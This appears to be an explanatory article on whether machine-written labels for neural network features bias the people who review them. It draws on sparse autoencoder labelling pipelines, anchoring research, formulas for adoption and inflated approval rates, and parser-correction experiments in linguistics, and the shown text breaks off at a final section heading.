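# Do machine-suggested labels anchor people who interpret neural network features?

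## How neural network features get their labels, and what anchoring means

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside such a network. One of its main methods splits the network's internal activity into many small units, called features, and gives each a short description, called a feature label, such as "Arabic script" or "DNA sequences". A large network can have millions of features, far more than people can describe by hand, so since 2023 a language model has usually written the first label. People then search, correct and rate the labels, and use them to support arguments.

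Someone who checks a feature's label has often read it before looking at the evidence for it. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a suggested answer can pull a person's own answer towards it, and they call this anchoring. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether this happens with feature labels by randomly choosing who sees the machine's label. The evidence comes from related studies in which people corrected or approved a machine's labels for sentences, medical images or social media posts, so applying it to features is an inference.

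### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

The most obvious unit to describe is the neuron, a single number inside the network that rises and falls with the input. A neuron is active when its number is above zero. Many neurons are hard to describe individually because they are active on unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in an image-recognition network that is active on cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model they studied, no short label fits one neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

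The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes this as an efficient use of limited parameters, but says that single neurons seldom match a clear concept as a result. Superposition works because any one passage of text involves very few of the concepts, so their patterns of activity rarely interfere with each other. Each pattern is a direction in the network's activity. A "feature" is any neuron or direction that a researcher chooses to interpret as one unit.

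A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that recovers such directions. It rewrites the activity of the first network as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here x is the list of neuron activations at one point in a text, each d is a fixed direction, each f(x) is the strength of that direction at that point, and b is a constant. An encoder computes the strengths from x and sets any negative ones to zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from them. Training penalises both the squared error of the rebuilt x and the total of the strengths. The second penalty drives most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active on any given word.

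Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activity and focused on a version with 4,096 features, though their largest had 131,072. One of the 4,096 features is active on DNA sequences written as long strings of the capital letters A, T, C and G. DNA makes up only a tiny fraction of the examples that activate the neuron most correlated with that feature. One author scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

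A sparse autoencoder produces a set of unlabeled directions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) still count this among its drawbacks, because a person or a model has to study and interpret the texts on which a feature is most active, which can be difficult.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

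In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for automating that step in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 texts on which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active, and had it write a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token (a word or a piece of one) of a text. Each explanation's grade, called the simulation score, was the correlation between predicted and real activity. The team applied this method to all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's summary under the same title, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

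In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025, first circulated in 2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues applied the method to sparse autoencoders at scale and made it cheap. They put the cost of labelling a million features at $200. Their automated labelling pipeline is easiest to follow through a single feature, which is active on the word "buffer" and some related words.

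The pipeline begins by collecting activations. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model under study, in passages of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, about 15% of features were never active, so there was nothing to base their labels on. For the buffer feature, the record is a list of passages where it was active, with its strength on each active token.

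That list is too long to show to a language model, so the pipeline next selects 40 activating examples, each 32 tokens long. It can take the strongest ones or sample across the whole range from strong to weak, and this choice determines what the label will be.

The pipeline then marks the active tokens in each example, lists their strengths after it, and passes everything to a language model, in this case Llama 3.1 70B, which writes the label. The prompt specifies a concise description, not a list of possible ones. From the strongest examples of the buffer feature, the model produced a narrow label about the concept of a buffer, "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". From examples across the whole range, it produced a wider label that also included zones, cushions, and the words "buff, buffs, or Buffy", the last from the television series. A person who later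 reads either label sees only one description and isn't told that a different sample of examples would have produced another.

The last step is scoring, for which Paulo and colleagues mostly used two tests. In detection, a scoring model receives the label and five texts in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each to predict whether it activates the feature. Suppose one text mentions a buffer zone, another a rerun of *Buffy* and another a loaf of bread. A scorer that goes by the narrow label will correctly accept the buffer zone and reject the loaf, but will wrongly reject *Buffy*. In fuzzing, each text has some words marked, and the scorer has to tell the texts where the marked words are the active ones from those where the wrong words are marked, such as "zone" when the feature was active on "buffer".

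Both scores are shares of right answers, so a worthless label gets about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues measured a median of 0.51 for labels that they had assigned to features at random, and medians of 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing in their standard set-up. The buffer feature, and another that has to do with food, came out as follows:

| Feature | Examples shown to the labelling model | Label, shortened | Detection | Fuzzing |
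|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | strongest only | a buffer that separates, shields or protects | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Buffer | whole range | separation in space or time; buff, buffs, Buffy | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Food | strongest only | food and events with food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | whole range | words near prepositions, articles and words of possession | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The wider sample made one label much better and the other much worse. A label can also do well on one test and poorly on the other. The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" (the full version also mentions tone) scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It was good enough for recognising the active words when they were highlighted, but too vague for finding the texts that contained them.

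This design is still standard in 2026. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that it underlies most evaluations of how interpretable sparse autoencoders are, although they found fuzzing unreliable as a score and detection only the steadiest of four scores. Thescale and the models that write the labels are mainly what have changed. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lets users search more than 50 million features and other directions. They can search by the meaning of the label, in which case they see a feature's label before its examples.

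Labels on Neuronpedia can be very short. The method described in its *np_max-act-logits* shows a language model 24 tokens around each point of highest activity, the most active token, and the ten next words that the feature most promotes. It has produced labels such as "bleed", "Time words" and "letter u". Two models used this method to label the same feature of Google's Gemma 2. One wrote "con" and the other "science/tech". Beside both labels, the site displays the same snippet about a study population that was "non-consecutively included". Both labels reasonably describe the snippet, but they would lead a reader to look for quite different patterns.

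Longer labels for the same feature can also differ. A forum post from May 2026, *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, reports a trial in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 40 features by several methods. One feature got a label about Redbubble, a site that sells printed goods, by one method and a label about e-commerce listings in general by another. Neither label fits the feature's eighth-strongest example, an encyclopaedia-style article about an Indian forest bandit.

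Lin and Chanin (2026), who run Neuronpedia, acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that labeling involves a lot of discretion. They describe the usual settings, such as the prompt's wording and the choice of what to show the model, as "vibes-based". They have also begun to try an alternative, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder, which translates a network's activity into text without using examples. Given a feature's direction, it sometimes produces a passable label. Lin and Chanin call the experiment "super unscientific", and most labels people see still come from the older method.

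### What anchoring is

Tversky and Kahneman named anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the classic account of the bias. People often estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, but they tend to adjust too little. Their estimates are therefore biased towards the initial value, and different initial values lead to different estimates.

In their best-known demonstration, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65, even though the starting numbers had no bearing on the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce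 the effect.

People can also anchor on a starting point they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The students presumably multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated, and the descending order gives a larger partial result. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups adjusted far too little.

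A feature label differs from a number on a wheel in two ways. First, it consists of words, so people adjust it by widening, narrowing or replacing it, and there is no scale for measuring how far they have moved. Second, it carries information. Everybody in the wheel experiment could see that the number was random, and any movement towards it was an error. But a label that a capable model wrote after reading 40 examples is often roughly right, so a person who moves towards it may well end up closer to the truth. The working definition of anchoring for labels is therefore a shift in a person's answer towards the suggested label, compared with what the same person would have answered without it. This shift is hard to observe because nobody can give both answers with a fresh mind.

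The definition doesn't cover why the answer shifts, and the reasons differ a good deal. Suppose a researcher studying the buffer feature sees 20 activating examples, some strong and some weak, along with the narrow suggested label, about things that separate, shield or protect. Without the suggestion, the researcher would have written "buffers, but also buff and Buffy".

Anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense happens while the researcher is making an honest effort to interpret the feature. With the label in mind, the researcher sees the buffer zones and chemical buffers as the pattern and the *Buffy* passages as noise. The researcher edits the label a little, perhaps to "buffers and barriers, with some stray matches", and stops there. A different suggestion, such as "words containing the letters b-u-f-f", would have led the same person to a different final answer from the same examples,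 just as 10 and 65 led people to different estimates.

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine because it is a machine. Here, the researcher either notices *Buffy* and has a doubt but dismisses it, assuming the system is right, or doesn't look at the weaker examples. The researcher would have checked the same label if it had come from a new student.

The default effect can occur even when a researcher has no opinion about the machine and hardly any about the feature. The narrow label is already in the answer box, accepting it takes one click, and the researcher has 200 more features to get through. If asked an hour later what the feature responds to, the researcher might well mention *Buffy*. Showing the suggestion beside an empty box would remove the default but do nothing to stop anchoring.

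Deferring to the label can also be sensible. The researcher may know that the labelling model was given 40 examples, while the screen shows only 20, and conclude that the *Buffy* passages are probably rare. That would be wrong for this feature, because the narrow label came from only the strongest examples. But deferring to a better-informed source can be a good policy even if it sometimes fails, and unlike the other three, it depends on facts about the source that the researcher can check. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations of neurons were worse than those people wrote. Two years later, Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a human's. A reviewer therefore has more reason to defer to the machine now than in 2023.

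In all four cases the researcher ends up at or near the narrow label, so the cases can't be distinguished from final answers alone. Several can also occur at once, since a pre-filled label from a trusted system is an anchor, an authority and a default. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Leaving the answer box empty removes the default, and telling reviewers how often the labeller errs may reduce misplaced trust. Neither is likely to help much if the label has changed how someone reads the examples. The simpler fix then is to have the person answer before seeing the label.

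### Why the approval of a label carries weight

For most features, nobody knows the right label in advance. The DNA feature is an exception, because researchers can write a small program that recognises DNA and compare the feature with it, as Bricken and colleagues did. Automatic scores partly make up for the lack of known labels, but they depend on a language model's judgment, and a good score does not guarantee that a label is right. In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reported high error rates even among the most confident explanations by Bills and colleagues. Researchers therefore rely on people. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had no metric they trusted more than human judgment, and Feldhus and Kopf list seven studies in which people evaluated machine-written descriptions for qualities ranging from correctness to readability.

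Human ratings also lend credibility to the automatic scores. Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well a label fitted a given text, for 81 labels and 700 texts in all. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.59 for detection scores. The raters had to see the label to judge it. This would not affect the correlations if it made everyone more lenient by the same amount, because they depend only on the order of the ratings. But if it made people more lenient towards labels that merely sound plausible, the ratings would be less accurate, and their correlation with the scores would be weaker evidence that the scores are accurate.

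Machine-written labels are beginning to be used outside research. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a machine wrote a text and explains each verdict by listing the features that contributed most, with their machine-written labels. A teacher or an editor who reads such a list has no practical way to inspect the features, and relies on somebody having checked the labels. If the checker could see the label and was influenced by it, their approval partly repeats the machine's output, and is weaker evidence than the same description from someone who reached it independently.

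## How anchoring is measured, and how it inflates agreement

Suppose reviewers approve 81% of a machine's labels. They might have written the same labels themselves in 81% of cases, which would make their approval as good as an independent answer. Or they might have done so in only 50% of cases and gone along with the machine in most of the others. Measuring anchoring therefore also requires knowing how often people match the machine when they haven't seen its label.

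### The adoption rate

Call that second number c, for the share of cases in which unaided people agree with the machine. Assume that these people still agree when the label is on the screen. Of the remaining cases, 1 − c, people switch to the machine's label in a share a, which is the adoption rate. Then:

aided agreement = c + a(1 − c)

If c is 0.6 and a is 0.5, 60 cases in 100 match from the start and 20 of the other 40 switch, so aided agreement is 80%. An experimenter who has observed both agreement rates can work backwards:

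a = (aided agreement − c) / (1 − c)

For the reviewers above, if c is 0.5, this gives 0.31/0.5, or 0.62. The division matters because a suggestion can't raise agreement much when agreement is already high. Rises from 60% to 80% and from 90% to 95% both imply an adoption rate of 0.5, though the first is four times as large.

Economists use the same formula to study persuasion. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced a version of it in 2007 to estimate how many viewers Fox News won over to Republican candidates. Jun and Lee (2018) defined the quantity exactly in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. Of the people who would not have acted without a message, it is the share who act after receiving it.

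The formula assumes that nobody moves away from the suggestion. But a reviewer who distrusts the machine might reject a label they would otherwise have written. If a tenth of the people who would have agreed do this, aided agreement in the example with c = 0.6 drops from 80% to 74%, and the formula returns 0.35 although the true adoption rate is still 0.5. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, show that when such backlash is possible the formula gives a lower limit on the adoption rate, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, report the same for a wider family of causal estimates. The upper limit is aided agreement divided by 1 − c, capped at 1. It is informative only when aided and unaided agreement add up to less than 1, which is unlikely if the machine's labels are good.

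Another way to get the rate is to ask people for an answer, show them the machine's, and let them revise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the number of switches to the machine's answer divided by the number of initial disagreements. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, likewise define reliance as the probability that a person switches to the machine's answer given that they initially disagreed, and point out that it has no meaning where the two initially agree. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 had people answer first.

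That design is convenient, but it changes the task. As Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, people may anchor on their own first answer. Someone who has just typed "buffers, but also buff and Buffy" already has an answer to defend, unlike a reviewer who sees the machine's label first. The switch fraction may therefore underestimate how much the label influences that reviewer.

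Either calculation also needs a rule for when two feature labels count as the same. For example, the rule has to specify whether "buffers and barriers" matches "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". A looser rule raises both agreement rates and may also change the adoption rate.

### When suggestions raise accuracy

Whether a high adoption rate is a problem depends on which suggestions people adopt. Let m be the machine's accuracy. Let h_r be the accuracy of unaided people on items where the machine is right, and h_w their accuracy where it is wrong. There are also two adoption rates: a_r, for people who would have been wrong and switch to a right suggestion, and a_w, for people who would have been right and switch to a wrong one. Right suggestions then add m·a_r·(1 − h_r) to accuracy, and wrong ones take away (1 − m)·a_w·h_w. Showing suggestions raises accuracy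 only if

m·a_r·(1 − h_r) > (1 − m)·a_w·h_w

An invented example shows how much the results depend on the machine. Without suggestions, people correctly label 80% of the items the machine gets right (h_r = 0.8) and 60% of the items it gets wrong (h_w = 0.6). They adopt right suggestions more readily than wrong ones (a_r = 0.7, a_w = 0.5). The agreement figures assume that each item has only two possible answers, so a person and the machine agree whenever both are wrong.

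| | Machine 62% right | Machine 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without suggestions | 72.4% | 76.0% |
| Gain from right suggestions | 8.7 points | 11.2 points |
| Loss from wrong suggestions | 11.4 points | 6.0 points |
| Accuracy with suggestions | 69.7% | 81.2% |
| Agreement with the machine, without suggestions | 64.8% | 72.0% |
| Agreement with the machine, with suggestions | 84.9% | 89.2% |

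Help from the machine breaks even when the machine is right about 68% of the time. Below that, people do worse with help than without. At 62%, help raises people's agreement with the machine by 20 points but lowers their accuracy by almost three, so agreement would be a misleading sign of quality. The aided people are still more accurate than the machine, at 69.7% against 62%, which meets the standard Schoeffer and colleagues call complementarity, where human involvement improves on the machine alone. In a study without an unaided condition, this result would look like a success because the drop in people's accuracy would not be visible.

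In the terms Raees and Papangelis describe, a_r is relative AI reliance and 1 − a_w is relative self-reliance; about half of their 22 studies used each measure. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides a_r by a_w, which gives 1.4 in the example. A ratio above 1 means people can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but it doesn't guarantee that advice helps them. For advice to help, the ratio would have to exceed 1.84 with the weaker machine but only 0.75 with the stronger one.

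Schoeffer and colleagues stress that accuracy can also improve when people have learned nothing about which suggestions to trust. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions with suggestions from a machine that is right 70% of the time, but can't tell the right suggestions from the wrong ones. If they follow a random 50% of the suggestions and reject the rest, they will be right 50% of the time on average. If they follow a random 90%, that rises to 66%.

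Guo and colleagues separate the harm of adopting too many suggestions from the harm of adopting the wrong ones. In the 62% column, people take the machine's answer in 57% of disagreements and reach 69.7%. They would reach 77% if they adopted suggestions just as often but chose the right ones first, and 85% if they adopted only the right ones. About half of the shortfall from 85% is therefore due to excess adoption and half to poor selection. When Guo and colleagues applied their version of this split to an experiment with law-school admission questions, poor selection accounted for most of the loss, although the original researchers had suspected over-reliance. Making the participants more sceptical of all suggestions would therefore have done little to help them.

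Feature labels can be partly right. The narrow buffer label misses *Buffy*, but a reviewer who would have written "chemistry" would still improve their answer by adopting it. In a number-estimation task, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* counts a switch to a less wrong answer as good reliance. A study of features would need to grade the quality of labels to do the same.

### What an approval rate reports

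In validation, unlike in labelling, the reviewer's verdict is supposed to measure how good the machine's labels are. Suppose 62 of 100 labels are right, and reviewers approve all of these and half of the other 38. They approve 81 labels, and the paper reports the set as 81% right.

If a share m of the labels is right, and reviewers approve all of those plus a share w of the wrong ones, the reported accuracy is m + w(1 − m). The inflation is largest for the least accurate sets. When w is one half, a set that is 20% right appears to be 60% right, while a set that is 90% right appears to be 95% right. Anchoring also shrinks the differences between labelling pipelines. With the same w, two pipelines with true accuracies of 50% and 70% appear to have accuracies of 75% and 85%, which halves the gap between them.

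Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work through the general case in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their judges are language models, but the algebra is the same for people. If reviewers also reject some right labels, the error can go either way. A judge who accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it above. A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 undoes this. With k for the share of right labels that reviewers keep,

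true accuracy = (approval rate − w) / (k − w)

which turns 81% back into 62% when k is 1 and w is 0.5. Somebody has to estimate k and w on items with known answers, and for most features there are none. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples it takes about 200 such items to get a 95% confidence interval narrower than ten points.

The correction also becomes more sensitive to small errors when reviewers approve nearly everything. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that a mismatch between the assumed and real error rates distorts the estimate more when the judge is poor at telling right from wrong. If reviewers approve 90% of wrong labels, the set in which 62% of labels are correct gets an approval rate of 96.2%. An analyst who assumes that reviewers approve only 85% of wrong labels would then estimate that 75% of the labels are correct. If reviewers approved half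 the wrong labels, the same five-point underestimate would give 65%.

Inflated approval alone does not prove anchoring, because reviewers who approve a wrong label may have adopted the machine's mistake or may have made the same one unaided. If reviewers approve wrong labels half the time, a_w is 0.5 when nobody would have made the mistake unaided, but only about 0.17 when 40% would have. The published figure is equally wrong in both cases, but hiding the label would fix much less of the problem in the second.

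Agreement between reviewers rises as well, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose two reviewers make a yes-or-no judgment, and each independently matches the machine 60% of the time. They agree with each other in 52% of cases, barely above the 50% expected from coin flips. If both now see the machine's answer and adopt it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed with it, each matches it 80% of the time and they agree with each other in 68% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, rises from 0.04 to 0.36 if the machine suggests "yes" and "no" equally often. Kappa can't remove the effect because it doesn't account for the reviewers having seen the same suggestions.

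The rise in agreement can be small. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators agreed with a language model's emotion labels, and with each other, 70–80% of the time when the labels were visible, and only slightly less when they were hidden. But the study had only two annotators and 40 texts in the first round, and the hidden round came second, so the annotators may still have been influenced by the labels they had seen earlier. Working without the labels took about 50% longer, and the team went back to showing them.

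### Is following good advice a bias?

Collins (2025) argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that much of what researchers call anchoring is sensible behaviour. The essay's main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that the machine was 85% accurate and chose practice items to match that figure, but on the main task of one experiment it was right about 60% of the time. Where the machine was wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than people working alone, and the researchers took this as evidence that anchoring bias did harm.

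Collins replies that the workers could have avoided these losses only by ignoring advice they had good reason to trust. When the machine was right, the aided groups did much better than people working alone. Each change that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow right advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time and believes the machine is right 85% of the time, with unrelated errors. On those figures, when the two disagree on a pass-or-fail question, the machine is right 79% of the time. Without special insight into that student, the worker should take the machine's answer in every disagreement, which is an adoption rate of 1. If the machine is really right 60% of the time, the two are equally likely to be right when they disagree, and adopting the machine's answer gains nothing. The worker reasoned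 correctly from a false accuracy figure that the experimenters had supplied.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can show that people are biased only if it gives them enough information to work out the best response. They found 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in human judgment, and only 10 of these met the standard in at least one condition.

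Collins's second objection is that the first of Rastogi and colleagues' experiments measured adjustment only by disagreement with the machine, which can't distinguish a worker who adjusts too little from one who simply defers. The essay also contends that people follow good advice too little more often than too much, citing a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

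These are good reasons to avoid the word "bias" for a shift whose cause is unknown, but they are much weaker reasons to trust approval rates. A reviewer who rightly concludes that the machine is more accurate, and accepts its label in every disagreement, will approve every label whether 60% or 95% of them are right. That may be the best way to get usable labels, but the approval rate then gives no information about how many are wrong.

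### What each design can identify

An experiment with an unaided condition randomly assigns people to see the suggestion or not, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did with crowdworkers and a language model's labels. It gives the agreement rates with and without the suggestion, which together give the adoption rate or a lower limit on it. If the right answers are known, it also gives a_r and a_w separately. Random assignment matters because reviewers who choose to look at a label may already be less sure than those who don't. But the experiment can't separate anchoring from automation bias or the default effect without further conditions, such as an empty answer box or a label presented as a student's work.

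A narrower measurement comes from swapping in labels that the experimenters know are wrong and counting how many the reviewers accept, as Rastogi and colleagues did by reversing eight of the machine's predictions. This gives w without requiring the right answers for the rest of the set. To get a_w from w, experimenters need unaided people's answers to the same items. The planted errors must also resemble the machine's own. If they are easier to spot, reviewers will look more careful than they are. For example, estimating w at 0.4 when it is really 0.5 would correct the 81% approval rate to 68% instead of 62%.

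When nobody knows the right label, a judge can rate labels from aided people, unaided people and the machine against the activating examples, with the labels in random order and their sources hidden. This can show whether seeing the suggestion led people to better labels, which the adoption rate can't show. Hiding the sources stops the judge from favouring a label because it came from the machine, but a label's wording can still anchor them. In *From Pre-labeling to Production* (2025), three experts labelled 200 records without seeing the machine's labels, and their majority answer became the standard for judging the machine. The machine's suggestions therefore could not have inflated that estimate of its accuracy. Measuring how much the suggestions influence reviewers would require a separate group that sees them.

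## Experiments in which linguists corrected a parser's output or worked from scratch

Labelling millions of words by hand is slow, so most linguistics projects that build labelled collections of text have a program label the text first and then pay people to correct it. Since the early 1990s, several projects have compared aided and unaided annotators to test whether this changes the labels. Annotators choose from a fixed list and follow written guidelines, so they have less room for interpretation than people labelling neural network features. This makes errors easier to count, but it may also make suggestions less influential than they would be for free-form descriptions.

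The sentence "you need help" shows the two kinds of label involved. A part-of-speech tag gives a word's grammatical category. Here "you" is a pronoun, "need" is a verb and "help" is a noun. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and names the relation. "Need" is the head of "you", its subject, and "help", its object. A program that assigns tags is a tagger, and one that builds trees is a parser. Either may wrongly treat "help" as a verb, as if the sentence were "you need to help".

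### The experiment that justified correcting

*Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes an experiment from the start of the Penn Treebank, a collection of over 4.5 million words of American English. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four 2,000-word texts from scratch, then corrected a tagger's output for four others. Tagging from scratch took 44 minutes per 1,000 words, and correcting took 20. On average, two annotators agreed on 92.8% of words when tagging from scratch and 95.9% when correcting. Agreement when correcting rises to 96.5% without one text that repeatedly contained a symbol for formulas, which the guidelines didn't cover.

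Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better tags, because two annotators who miss the same mistake by the tagger still agree with each other. Marcus and colleagues so also compared the annotators' tags with a benchmark, a carefully corrected version of the texts' existing tags. Annotators differed from the benchmark on 5.4% of words when they tagged from scratch and on 4.0% when they corrected. Correcting therefore appeared more accurate, as well as faster and more consistent.

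The design favoured correcting, however. All four annotators tagged from scratch first, when they had the least practice, and their training had consisted of 15 hours of correcting and only 6 of tagging from scratch. Practice could explain some of the 1.4-point gap in accuracy, but the experiment can't show how much. Builders of German, French and Arabic treebanks nevertheless adopted correcting, which is still in use. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a collection of medieval Latin documents for which an annotator corrected a model's output in two passes, one for the words' tags and forms and one for the syntax.

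### Three versions of the same sentences

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) ran the most direct test of anchoring in this field, reported in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*. Their five annotators were MIT students majoring or minoring in linguistics. They had trained for two months and then spent five months on an annotation project, in which each annotated about 800 sentences and reviewed about as many. The experiment used 360 sentences (6,979 tokens) from essays by upper-intermediate learners of English.

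For each sentence, the experimenters randomly assigned the five people to roles. One annotated the sentence from scratch, and another reviewed that annotation. A third reviewed the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth reviewed the output of the RBG parser. Each parser was paired with a tagger. Each of the three reviewed versions could serve as a gold standard, the set of answers against which researchers score parsers. The fifth person later judged the places where the versions differed.

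Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels, so trust in machines can't explain much of the influence, although experienced reviewers may have recognised typical parser errors. They also had to act on every word, either deleting a mark to approve the word's labels or adding a correction after the mark. Approving was still less work than correcting, but the default effect was weaker than in an interface that treats unchanged labels as approved.

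Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three standards. Each score below is the percentage of words for which the parser got both the head and the relation right.

| Standard made by reviewing | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| a person's annotation | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers tied on the human-based standard, but each scored higher than the other on the standard made from its own output. A developer who used either parser-based standard to choose between them would have picked the parser that supplied the first draft of that standard.

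Turbo's measured error rate fell from 17.7% against the human-based standard to 10.8% against the standard based on its own output, a reduction of 39%. RBG's fell by 32%, and for part-of-speech tags both error rates fell by about half. These reductions are calculated in the same way as the adoption rate in the previous section, with agreement with the human-based standard used as the unaided agreement. Reviewers adopted the parser's head and relation in roughly a third of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen something else.

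Each parser also scored two to three points higher on the standard drafted by the other parser than on the human-based one. Both were trained on the same treebank, and they gave the same head and relation for 87% of words. When a reviewer left one of these shared answers unchanged, it counted as correct for both parsers. Scoring a parser on a standard drafted by a different parser therefore doesn't remove the inflation, at least if the two produce similar output.

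### Which version was better

These scores show that the suggestions influenced reviewers, but not whether the influence did any harm. To test for harm, the fifth person acted as a judge and ranked the options wherever the human-based version differed from a parser-based one. The options were presented in random order, and the judge did not know their sources. The table gives the percentage of differences in which the judge preferred the human-based label.

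| Differences judged | Tag | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All differences from the Turbo-based version | 64% | 64% | 62% |
| All differences from the RBG-based version | 57% | 61% | 58% |
| Reviewer approved a label that only Turbo had proposed | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| Reviewer approved a label that only RBG had proposed | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| Reviewer approved a label that both parsers had proposed | 52% | 58% | 52% |

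Judges preferred the human-based labels overall, and by a wide margin when only one parser had proposed the label that the reviewer approved. When both parsers had proposed it, judges were almost evenly split on tags and relations but preferred the human-based head in 58% of cases, a statistically significant difference. Labels proposed by both parsers accounted for about half of all differences in heads and relations, and labels proposed by only one parser for about a quarter.

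The judgments also give a rough estimate of how much anchoring reduced the accuracy of the labels. The Turbo-based and human-based versions had different heads for 444 words. If the judges were always right, the Turbo-based version was worse on 284 of these and better on 160, a net loss of 124 heads, or 1.8% of all tokens. The same calculation gives a loss of 1.4% for heads in the RBG-based version, and less than 1% for tags in either version. Turbo's score rose by almost seven points when the standard came from its own output, so anchoring distorted the evaluation of the parser several times more than it reduced the accuracy of the labels.

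The evidence that quality suffered is weaker than the evidence of influence, because an annotator and a reviewer had both worked on each human-based sentence, while only a reviewer had worked on each parser-based version. Some of the judges' preference may reflect the extra person's work. That difference can't explain why each parser did best on the standard made from its own output, since every parser-based version had just one reviewer.

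Based on the split between shared and unshared labels, Berzak and colleagues proposed a hybrid scheme in which several parsers label the text, and people review the labels on which the parsers agree and annotate everything else from scratch. With Turbo and RBG, people would have had to annotate about 13% of the words from scratch. The scheme would keep most of the time savings from correcting parser output and avoid the suggestions that did the most harm.

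They did not test it, and it relies on parsers making different mistakes. On at least 5% of all words in their data, Turbo and RBG gave the same answer, and it differed from the human-based standard. Reviewers would still see these answers as suggestions. The judges' near-even split implies that many of these answers were defensible, but parsers trained on the same data could just as easily share a real error.

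In a separate study of 300 newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, Berzak and colleagues measured how well people agree when no program is involved. Two people annotated each sentence from scratch, and two others each reviewed one of the annotations. Agreement on tags was 94.8% before the review and 95.7% after it. Agreement on the head and relation together rose from 88.3% to 90.3%. By then, taggers had matched the Penn Treebank's tags more than 97% of the time for over a decade, so they agreed with the published standard more often than trained people agreed with each other. This may be because the standard came from correcting a tagger's output, or because the taggers had learned the treebank's conventions from nearly a million words of it, more than any student could study.

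### Studies that found little or no loss

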